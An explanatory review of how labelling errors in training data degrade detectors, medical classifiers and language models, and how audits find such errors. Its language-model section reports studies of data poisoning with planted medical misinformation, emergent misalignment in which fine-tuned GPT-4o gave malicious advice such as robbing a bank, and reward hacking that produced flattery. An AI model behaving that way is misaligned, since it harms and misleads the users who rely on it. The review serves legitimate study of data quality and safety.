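In the drone experiment, boxes that were off by only a pixel or two tripled the misses at the same level of false alarms. In some of these misses, the detector detected the drone but drew its box in the wrong place. That is less serious than missing it entirely, but position matters for a car, which should brake for a pedestrian in its path but not for one beside the road. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on dental X-rays in which wrongly sized boxes significantly reduced a model's ability to find calculus (hardened plaque).

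Chan, Gujarati and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, put five kinds of annotation fault into two traffic datasets and one medical X-ray dataset. Redundant boxes did the least damage. When they gave 10% of the objects in one traffic example the wrong class, the detector's mean average precision (the average over all classes) fell from 43 to 39.

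The same kind of error can lower a model's performance much more when the training set is smaller. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) describes a detector with labels for only 10% of KITTI. Randomly changing the classes of a fifth of the labelled objects cut its mean average precision from 47.2 to 35.9. *Every human makes mistakes*, a student project that tested two detectors on three datasets, also found that errors lowered performance most when the dataset or the objects were small.

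Researchers disagree about whether wrong boxes or wrong classes are worse. *FMG-Det* (2025) cites earlier work in which wrong boxes did far more damage, while *Building Blocks* reports that the two had comparable effects. In the student project, the detector YOLOv8 tolerated a few missing or inaccurate boxes but got worse with any share of wrong classes. The answer probably depends on the detector and on how far off the boxes are, so developers can't safely use someone else's experiment to decide how many errors their own detector can tolerate.

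### Wrong diagnoses in eye scans

Most of these errors were artificial, but *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined one that researchers had been making for years. The ODIR-5K dataset contains photographs of both eyes of about 3,300 patients, but its ready-made labels list only each patient's diseases, not which eye has them. Many developers therefore copied the patient's diagnoses to both eyes. In about half of the cases only one eye had the disease, so 26% of the copied disease labels were wrong.

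The dataset already contained the correct labels in the form of short notes doctors had written about each eye. Ullah and colleagues wrote a program to turn these notes into labels, trained the same network once on the copied labels and once on the corrected ones, and tested both models on 500 other patients. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

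| Disease | Patients in the test | Copied labels that were wrong | AUC, copied labels | AUC, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 158 | 20% | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Cataract | 32 | 26% | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| Glaucoma | 28 | 23% | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Macular degeneration | 26 | 14% | 0.885 | 0.888 |
| Pathological myopia | 25 | 23% | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 16 | 6% | 0.748 | 0.900 |

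The only large gain was for hypertensive retinopathy, the rarest disease in the test, in which high blood pressure damages the retina. With thresholds chosen to give about 10% false alarms, the model trained on copied labels detected 6 of the 16 patients with the disease, and the one trained on corrected labels detected 11. Sixteen patients is a very small sample, but the difference in AUC was statistically significant, and the AUC of a second type of network also rose, from 0.833 to 0.881.

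It is unclear why this disease gained the most, since it usually affects both eyes and had the smallest share of wrong labels. Rarity alone doesn't explain it, because results for myopia barely changed and those for glaucoma got worse. The average gain over all categories, from 0.884 to 0.911, was no longer significant after Ullah and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. On a separate set of 3,662 photographs, the AUC for detecting diabetic retinopathy rose from 0.937 to about 0.98, which is better evidence that the copied labels did general harm.

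A second faulty version of the labels shows more clearly how labeling errors can make a model miss a rare disease. A popular file for the same dataset allows only one diagnosis per eye, but hypertensive retinopathy often accompanies diabetic retinopathy, which is much more common. Ullah and colleagues imitated the file with a rule that gave diabetic retinopathy priority, which removed the hypertensive retinopathy label from 61 of the 136 training eyes that had it. The model then detected hypertensive retinopathy in 7 of the 16 patients with the disease, down from 11 with complete labels. Its average AUC over all categories fell only from 0.911 to 0.905, so a developer who looked only at the average would not have noticed the problem.

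*3D Annotation Of Arbitrary Objects In The Wild* (2021) tested a model trained on automatically produced outlines of objects. For large objects such as boxes and barriers, the model's outlines were about as accurate as its training labels or better, which suggests that errors in the labels had averaged out. For scooters, the labels overlapped the true shape by 81%, but the model's outlines overlapped it by only 63%. The paper attributes such failures to small details that were consistently missing from the labels.

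### Retraining on corrected labels

Correcting real errors usually helps, as it did with the KAIST pedestrian labels, but the gain varies widely. In the drone videos, Koksal and colleagues used software to realign the boxes, and human reviewers preferred the new version for 66 of 100 videos. Retraining reduced the share of missed drones from 2.5% to 2.0%. When they corrected the test labels as well, the figure was 1.2%, so some of the remaining "misses" had been errors in the test labels. In *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, a team of professionals relabelled parts of two large photograph collections, Open Images and COCO. Detectors improved on Open Images, but only by some measures on COCO.

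In the KITTI experiment with wrong classes, a program tried to correct the labels automatically. It replaced a label when the model consistently predicted another class for slightly altered copies of the image. Label accuracy rose from 87% to 96%, and the detector regained about 60% of the precision it had lost. The 4% of labels that remained wrong still lowered its precision by nearly five points.

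How much it helps to recheck labels depends on how the developer selected the examples. Forhad and Shi used 20% of a fixed labelling budget to relabel a random sample of the images already labelled. This hardly changed a model trained on randomly selected images, but it visibly improved one trained by active learning, even though the second labels came from the same error-prone annotator.

### From test scores to accidents

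An average score can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Chan and colleagues give the example of a street scene in which a detector would get the same mean average precision whether it mistook a person or a bus for a train. They designed a score that counts confusion between very different things, such as a person and a train, four times as heavily as confusion between similar ones. It also leaves out objects that the detector got wrong even with clean labels. When they gave 10% of the objects the wrong class, this score fell by 31%, while mean average precision fell by 9%.

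None of these experiments measured whether a car braked or crashed, or whether a doctor changed a diagnosis. Chan and colleagues list accidents that each fault might cause, such as a head-on collision with a car like one the annotators left out, but these are hypothetical. The eye study comes closest to measuring harm, because it counts patients whose disease the model would have missed. Whether those patients would have been harmed also depends on whether a doctor would have diagnosed them anyway.

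Koksal and colleagues report that the detector trained with blocks of missing boxes overlooked 9.2% of the drones, but not how many of those misses came in a row. The number of consecutive misses matters for vehicles because tracking software can bridge a short gap in detections.

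## Experiments on language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word, or part of a word, comes next. Developers train it in several stages, and bad data can enter at each one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a reward model trained on people's choices between responses, or from a program that compares the model's final answer with a recorded one.

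Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model answers questions on any subject, so bad training data about one subject can affect its answers about others.

### False medical statements in pretraining text

Nobody checks every sentence of a pretraining dataset, and some are false. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a widely used collection of training text with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the text was enough to make the models produce more harmful medical statements. These models did as well on standard medical tests as models trained on the original text, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

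Image networks could learn from mostly wrong labels because the errors were random, but the planted statements all pushed the model in similar directions. The false articles' share of the whole collection also understates their influence, because a model learns about a treatment mainly from text that mentions it, and a modest number of false articles can make up much of that text. Because Alber and colleagues planted the articles deliberately, their experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about the scattered mistakes that people publish in good faith.

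### Fine-tuning on wrong advice

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on many subjects. Researchers first reported it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested whether wrong advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. The team fine-tuned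 a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

The researchers tested the copies with 44 questions. Ten were about health, but most were on subjects unrelated to the training data. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All the incorrect datasets caused significant misalignment. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The correct datasets did not cause significant misalignment, though they contained the same number of examples from the same fields, so the wrong answers must have caused the difference.

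Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap. Models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the team classed as incoherent and replaced with new ones. Still, subtle errors appear to be at least as harmful as obvious ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

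Wang and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to the many kinds of character a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. When the model then trains on wrong advice, it can reduce its loss by becoming more like a character who would give such advice. The model also takes on that character's other habits, even though the new training data contained no examples of them.

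To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for components that had become more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers. The most important one, which they named the "toxic persona", is active in ordinary text mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them, which is good evidence that the component helps to cause the behaviour. It is not the whole explanation, because several components linked to sarcasm had similar effects, and different datasets activated different combinations of them.

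Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team rewarded the model for inaccurate answers, giving it only scores and no examples of wrong advice. In its reasoning, the misaligned model sometimes described itself as playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

The general misbehaviour was easy to remove. After the team fine-tuned a misaligned model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, almost none of its answers were misaligned, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. The original fault, writing insecure code, was harder to remove. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tested only for malicious answers might therefore think the model was repaired when it still wrote insecure code.

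In these experiments, every answer in the bad datasets was written by a language model and wrong by design. Fine-tuning on text written by people had milder effects. Models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. A company that collects advice from real experts will normally get mostly correct answers with some errors, so it needs to know how many errors are too many.

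### How much wrong fine-tuning data is too much

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also trained models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed right and wrong answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with computer code, 75% had to be wrong. The toxic persona component was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, although the test questions did not yet detect any misalignment.

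In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. Another language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same field.

The paper contradicts itself about its results. The abstract states that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field but not moral behaviour. The results section calls the effect of the same amounts insignificant on both, and the discussion reports a tenfold increase in dangerous and misaligned answers. The detailed results resolve most of the contradiction. The table shows how many answers, out of about 100, the grader rated poor or dangerous when the wrong examples were obviously wrong.

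| Wrong examples in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (original GPT-4o) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

With up to 25% of the examples wrong, bad answers were about as rare as in the original model. They became noticeable at 50% and very common at 75%. This fits the theory for errors that don't all agree with one another, because the correct answers remain the most consistent pattern until they are outnumbered.

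The claim that small amounts of wrong data cause dramatic damage must rest on the answers that the grader called "excellent". The original GPT-4o gave 89 excellent answers in finance, 92 in health and 78 in law. With 10% wrong data, this fell to 16, 42 and 9. With 25% wrong data, the numbers were almost the same, at 14, 44 and 5. If wrong examples had caused the drop, more of them should have made it clearly worse. Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones. Ouyang and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning a model on only correct answers, but they did not. The point for 100% correct data in their graphs is the original GPT-4o.

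The paper's results only partly support its claim that subtle errors are especially harmful. When 75% of the training data was wrong, the finance model gave bad answers to 6% of finance questions after training on subtle errors and 58% after training on obvious ones. Subtle errors were worse on moral questions unrelated to the model's field, but only when 90% of the data was wrong. At that level, the finance model gave "evil" answers 39% of the time after training on subtle errors and 23% after training on obvious ones. When half of the data or less was wrong, the finance and law models gave no such answers. The health model's results on moral questions are unusable because the published table repeats the finance figures.

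Two of the three authors work at Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and annotation services, and this commercial interest may have influenced how they described their results. They conclude that developers need extremely careful data curation. Their figures suggest that developers can tolerate more errors than this conclusion implies, at least by the measure used, but that measure is too coarse for a high-risk system. If a model gives no bad answers to 100 questions, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A health service that answers 10,000 questions a day could then give up to 300 bad answers daily.

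The two studies also differ on how much wrong data causes misalignment. The OpenAI team found misalignment when 25% of the health data was wrong, while Ouyang's group found none when 50% of the finance or law data was wrong. Both used GPT-4o and the same number of examples, but their fields and test questions differed, so neither figure is a safe limit for another system.

The rest of the training data also seems to matter. While testing a tool for reading models' internal activity, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned two small open models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice. Half of each dataset was ordinary chat. Only one of the six models showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18% of its answers, and they conclude that the chat data had suppressed it. They infer this indirectly, from the effect of similar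 data on models trained without the chat. Saxena (2026) gives an idea of the usual effect in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, where three other models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time.

Most commercial fine-tuning data is varied, so a batch of bad examples is unlikely to make a model malicious in general. They can still cause harm in their own field. For example, a medical assistant that gives bad medical advice is dangerous even if it behaves well otherwise. Passing a standard test is only limited evidence that a model is safe, because Saxena found that models trained on harmful advice can pass such tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble their training.

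### How a wrong comparison reaches the final model

It is easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses. They then train a reward model to give every response a score, s. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

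Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the probabilities they imply match the annotators' recorded choices. If careful annotators would prefer accurate answers to vague ones in 80% of comparisons, the model learns a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the annotators click the wrong button in a fifth of cases, they choose the accurate answer only 68% of the time, and the difference shrinks to 0.75. The accurate answer still scores higher, just as random label errors don't change a two-class model's ranking.

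A bias shared by annotators can reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. If annotators don't check facts and choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.41 higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would only make the estimate of this difference more precise, and the ranking would still be wrong.

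The comparisons affect the final model only through the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the final model writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the highest-scoring kinds more common. Responses that the reward model overrates tend to score near the top, so the final model learns to produce more of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this stage amplifies errors in the preference data. Engineers call the result reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without giving better answers. A reward for pleasing users can produce flattery in this way, as in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

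### How many recorded preferences are wrong

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. When Pan and colleagues checked it with Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled examples, the program flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels (39%). Another estimate is that about 25% of the dataset's comparisons are "flipped", meaning that the worse response is recorded as the chosen one.

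Cleanlab flags a label when it conflicts with the prediction of a model trained on similar data. Either the label or the prediction may be wrong, so neither figure is a plain error rate. Pan's group did not report having people check the flagged labels.

The high figure may also come from how they prepared the data. HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons in its training set, exactly half the number of labels they checked, so they apparently split each pair and labelled one response good and the other bad. But an annotator who picks the better of two poor responses has not called it good, so Cleanlab could flag the "good" label even though the annotator made no mistake.

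Their results for four other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% to 6.1% of the labels in the three datasets that contain ratings of individual responses. It flagged 48% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons. A program with no ability to tell preferred responses from rejected ones would disagree with about half of the labels.

The 25% figure depends on who or what decides the right choice. Suppose a dataset has only careful annotators, and half its comparisons have a clear winner while the other half are toss-ups. A second careful person would agree with every clear choice and half of the toss-ups, and so would disagree with 25% of the labels even though nobody had made an error.

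The true error rate could also be higher than either estimate, because a program that relies on a model's predictions won't flag systematic errors the model has learned.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Different values can explain why two people disagree, but they don't easily explain why one person gives the same response very different ratings. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two public datasets, PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers counted a pair of very similar items as inconsistent if the same person's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points.

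The median PluriHarms annotator was inconsistent on 36.7% of such pairs, and the median PRISM annotator on 56.4%. The PRISM median is less reliable. Only 19.9% of all PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so a minority of consistent annotators must have supplied most of the pairs, and many of the others probably had only one or two each. In PluriHarms, 35.7% of all pairs were inconsistent, which is close to the median.

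Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as changes of opinion. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave one wording of a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating and another wording zero. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where the content was identical but the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases and seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot in another 32%. For instance, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

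This inconsistency may not fully cancel out in an average over many people, because it doesn't seem to be entirely random. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings might therefore learn to be more permissive than one trained on the consistent annotators' ratings.

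Part of this pattern could have a less worrying explanation. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh annotators will look more reliable than moderate ones. Filtering out the "inconsistent" annotators would then mainly remove the lenient ones. Ghafouri's group did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

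### Correcting the reward model

If faulty comparisons make a model less safe, correcting for them should make it safer. Pan's group tested this in a second paper, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They started with three preference datasets whose labels they treated as correct. They set aside 5% of the training labels and flipped some of the rest, with a different chance of a flip for each response. Their method then used the clean 5% to try to correct for the flipped labels.

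It estimates two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response carries a bad label, and ν(x), the chance that a bad one carries a good label. With those rates, it can recover the probability that the response is truly good:

P(good) = (P(labelled good) − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This is the formula for class-dependent errors solved for the true probability. If μ is 0.3, ν is 0.1 and 46% of similar responses are labelled good, the corrected probability is 60%. The method needs the clean examples because μ and ν cannot be estimated from the labels alone. It adjusts its estimates of μ and ν until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses, then trains the reward model with a loss function that accounts for the estimated errors.

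On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, a reward model trained on the faulty labels without correction predicted the true labels worse than guessing their average would have. The corrected model did better than that baseline and all the competing methods.

The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful responses, to train two language models. The table shows the share of responses that were safe when users tried to trick the models into helping with something harmful.

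| Language model | Safety test | Uncorrected labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5% | 75.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | HarmBench | 52.2% | 69.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | FFT | 39.9% | 58.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | DAN | 46.3% | 57.5% |

On HarmBench, unsafe responses from Qwen3-8B fell from 33.5% to 20.6%. Having some clean labels does not explain the whole gain, because FasTEN, another correction method that used them, reached only 68.9% on the same test, while a method from the group's first paper reached 72.7% without clean labels.

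This is the most direct evidence that errors in preference data can make a finished language model less safe, because the researchers traced the effect from the labels to the model's answers. But they created the errors themselves, and real annotators may make different ones. The comparison also does not include a language model whose reward model was trained only on the original labels, so it is unclear how much of the lost safety the correction recovered. In the group's first paper, which used different language models and a simpler pattern of errors, the gain on HarmBench was only one or two percentage points.

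### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers often do not need a reward model for mathematics and programming. The language model attempts a problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 if not. A common training method then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the average score for this group of attempts from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

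Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, gets it right 12 times and makes the same mistake the other 4 times. If the recorded answer is correct, training strengthens the 12 correct attempts. If the recorded answer matches the mistake, the average score is 0.25. Each mistaken attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. If the recorded answer is a number that none of the attempts reached, all 16 score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

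Several papers in 2025 nevertheless suggested that wrong answers hardly matter when training language models. In one, Shao and colleagues trained a model entirely on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was within 5% of that of a model trained on correct answers.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes this result because many of the "wrong" answers were right. Zhu and Kang checked 20 by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had rejected a correct answer because of its format. They removed 16.4% of the dataset with the help of newer AI models, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

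They then repeated the training with the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was now 9% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5% to 10% lower on competition problems. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format, so any improvement probably came from learning the format. This may also explain why earlier researchers saw gains from training on wrong answers.

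These errors were systematic because the wrong answers came from the same model's earlier attempts. During training, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, since it already tended to make the mistakes that now earned rewards. Using random numbers as answers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% less accurate than before training. These random errors could not cancel out as random errors did in the image experiments, because every recorded answer was wrong.

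Smaller amounts of wrong data did much less harm. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by about 1.5%, so "destructive" is too strong a word for the effect of the error rate in a reasonably careful dataset. But Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of error. They also tried five training methods that might reduce the damage. With half of the answers wrong, all five were still 3.1% to 7.3% less accurate than ordinary training on correct answers. One of these methods corrects for wrong answers mathematically, and it fell short even when given the true error rate. It assumes that errors are equally likely for every question, which was not the case.

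Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions, each paired with a database query that should find the answer. One researcher proposed corrections to a sample of 600 examples and another checked them. They found that 372 of the queries, or 62%, were wrong. They then trained five language models on both the original and corrected versions, and tested them on questions whose answers other people had already corrected. The models trained on the corrected queries were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate. Models trained on the original data with the mathematical correction still trailed those trained on the corrected queries by 5.1% to 16.3%. Such errors can be hard to notice in use, because a faulty query often runs normally and returns a plausible number.

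## Dataset audits: how many labels are wrong and how many can be found

Zhu and Kang found the errors in BIRD by checking 600 examples by hand. Few organisations can afford to check millions of labels this way, so in most audits a model flags suspicious labels and people review only those. The number of errors they confirm is a lower bound, because nobody checks the labels the model did not flag.

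Reviewers can be wrong too. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to accept a class suggested to them. For kitchen objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the suggestion raised the share of annotators who chose that class by about 17 percentage points, but it had no such effect in the driving dataset KITTI. An audit that shows reviewers the model's suggestion may therefore count some correct labels as errors.

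### Confident learning step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method behind Cleanlab, the program that Pan's group used to check preference data. The method estimates how many examples of each class carry each wrong label, using only the recorded labels and a model's predictions.

The auditor first splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on the example might reproduce a wrong label it had memorised.

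The auditor then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the model's average confidence in that class over the examples labelled with it. Suppose a dataset has 600 images labelled "pedestrian" and 400 labelled "cyclist", and the thresholds are 90% and 70% respectively. An image counts as a probable pedestrian if the model's confidence in "pedestrian" is at least 90%, and as a probable cyclist if its confidence in "cyclist" is at least 70%. Separate thresholds correct for a model's tendency to be more confident about one class, often the more common one. The auditor leaves images that reach neither threshold out of the count.

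| Recorded label | Probably pedestrian | Probably cyclist | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (600 images) | 380 | 20 | 200 |
| Cyclist (400 images) | 30 | 220 | 150 |

The suspected errors are the 20 "pedestrians" that are probably cyclists and the 30 "cyclists" that are probably pedestrians. The method scales each row up to the full number of images with that label to allow for the images left out. In the first row, 20 of the 400 counted images are suspect, which scales to 30 of 600. In the second, 30 of 250 are suspect, which scales to 48 of 400. The estimate is therefore 78 wrong labels, or 7.8% of the dataset.

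The auditor scores each image by subtracting the model's highest confidence in any other class from its confidence in the recorded label, then reviews the 78 images with the lowest scores.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their counting method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones, even if the model's confidence is somewhat off. In their example, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox", the threshold for "dog" is 80%, and an ideal model would be 90% confident that the picture shows a dog. The method still finds the error if a real model's confidence is less than ten points below that.

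The proof assumes that errors depend only on the class. That assumption fails when annotators miss pedestrians mainly in the dark, and the method won't flag those errors if the model has learned them.

Some of the labels the method does flag show that the list of classes is badly designed. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", which is correct but less specific. ImageNet also has two separate classes called "maillot".

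### Ten well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and two other researchers used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged example and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it as the only correct answer. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

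| Dataset | Contents | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 2,500 (a sample) | 1,870 | 10.1% |

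On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets were wrong. Experts then reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures to find out how many errors the method had missed. They spent 67 seconds on each picture, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers, and judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Because 89% of the pictures were unflagged, the researchers estimated that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20% than to the earlier estimate of 6%.

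That estimate depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged pictures counted as wrong, the recorded label was correct but another label also fitted. Without these pictures, the same figures give an error rate of about 9%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models on ImageNet, but it greatly changed their ranking on the pictures whose labels had been wrong. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks learn more of the annotators' systematic errors. The audit's design may also have contributed, because the researchers had used ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to ResNet-18, to help select these pictures and suggest their corrections.

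### Driving datasets

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) audited labels that commercial vendors had produced for self-driving research. Its program, Fixy, uses a model that draws boxes around objects in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Fixy links these boxes across frames into one track per object, then looks for tracks with no human label.

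It then scores each track by how typical its size and speed are of objects people have already labelled. In one example, a truck's volume in two frames and its speed between them have likelihoods of 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21. The track's score is the average of their logarithms, −1.17. Auditors check the highest-scoring tracks first. A box whose size jumps from frame to frame gets a low score and is probably the model's mistake.

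In the public Lyft Level 5 dataset, Kang and colleagues found errors in 32 of the 46 scenes they searched, including unlabelled moving cars within 20 metres of the vehicle. That is 70% of scenes, not of labels, since a scene contains many objects and a single error is enough to count it. There were too many errors to list them all, so the team measured how many Fixy, their tool for finding label errors, could catch in one 15-second scene from a private dataset, which they checked completely. Annotators had missed 24 objects in that scene, and Fixy's top suggestions included 18 of them. Fixy also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed, which was close to the vehicle but visible for less than a second.

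*From Label Error Detection to Correction* describes an audit in which crowd workers searched 1,497 KITTI images for every pedestrian, without relying on flagged labels. For each box, at least 11 people then said whether it contained a real human, and at least 11 said what the person was doing. The combined answers gave a probability that the box showed a pedestrian.

The researchers found that 18% of the pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate by their strict count, with 97 people overlooked and 109 boxes badly placed. This count includes only pedestrians at least 25 pixels high, with a probability of at least 80%, outside the areas that KITTI marks "don't care". Raising the minimum height to 40 pixels would lower the figure to about 13%. Including people of any size, in any area, with a probability of at least 50% would raise it to 49%.

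Penquitt and colleagues extended the search to more kinds of objects and three other datasets. The table shows the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. The strict count covers objects at least 40 pixels high with a probability of at least 80%, and the loose count covers all objects with a probability of at least 50%.

| Dataset | Missing (strict) | Misplaced box (strict) | Wrong class (strict) | Missing (loose) |
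|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 8.4% |
| KITTI (streets) | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 57.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 11.6% |

The paper's conclusion that missing objects are the main kind of error in all four datasets holds only for the loose count. In the strict count, misplaced boxes outnumber missing objects in three of the four. Experts who checked a sample estimated that the new labels still miss about 12% of the visible objects in KITTI, down from 42% in the original labels.

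KITTI's annotators seem to have overlooked pedestrians more often than other objects. With the same limits on size and probability, the pedestrian audit found that the number of overlooked pedestrians was 5% to 9% of the number of pedestrian labels, depending on whether "don't care" areas count. The figure for all classes together is 2.4%.

### Chest X-rays labelled from written reports

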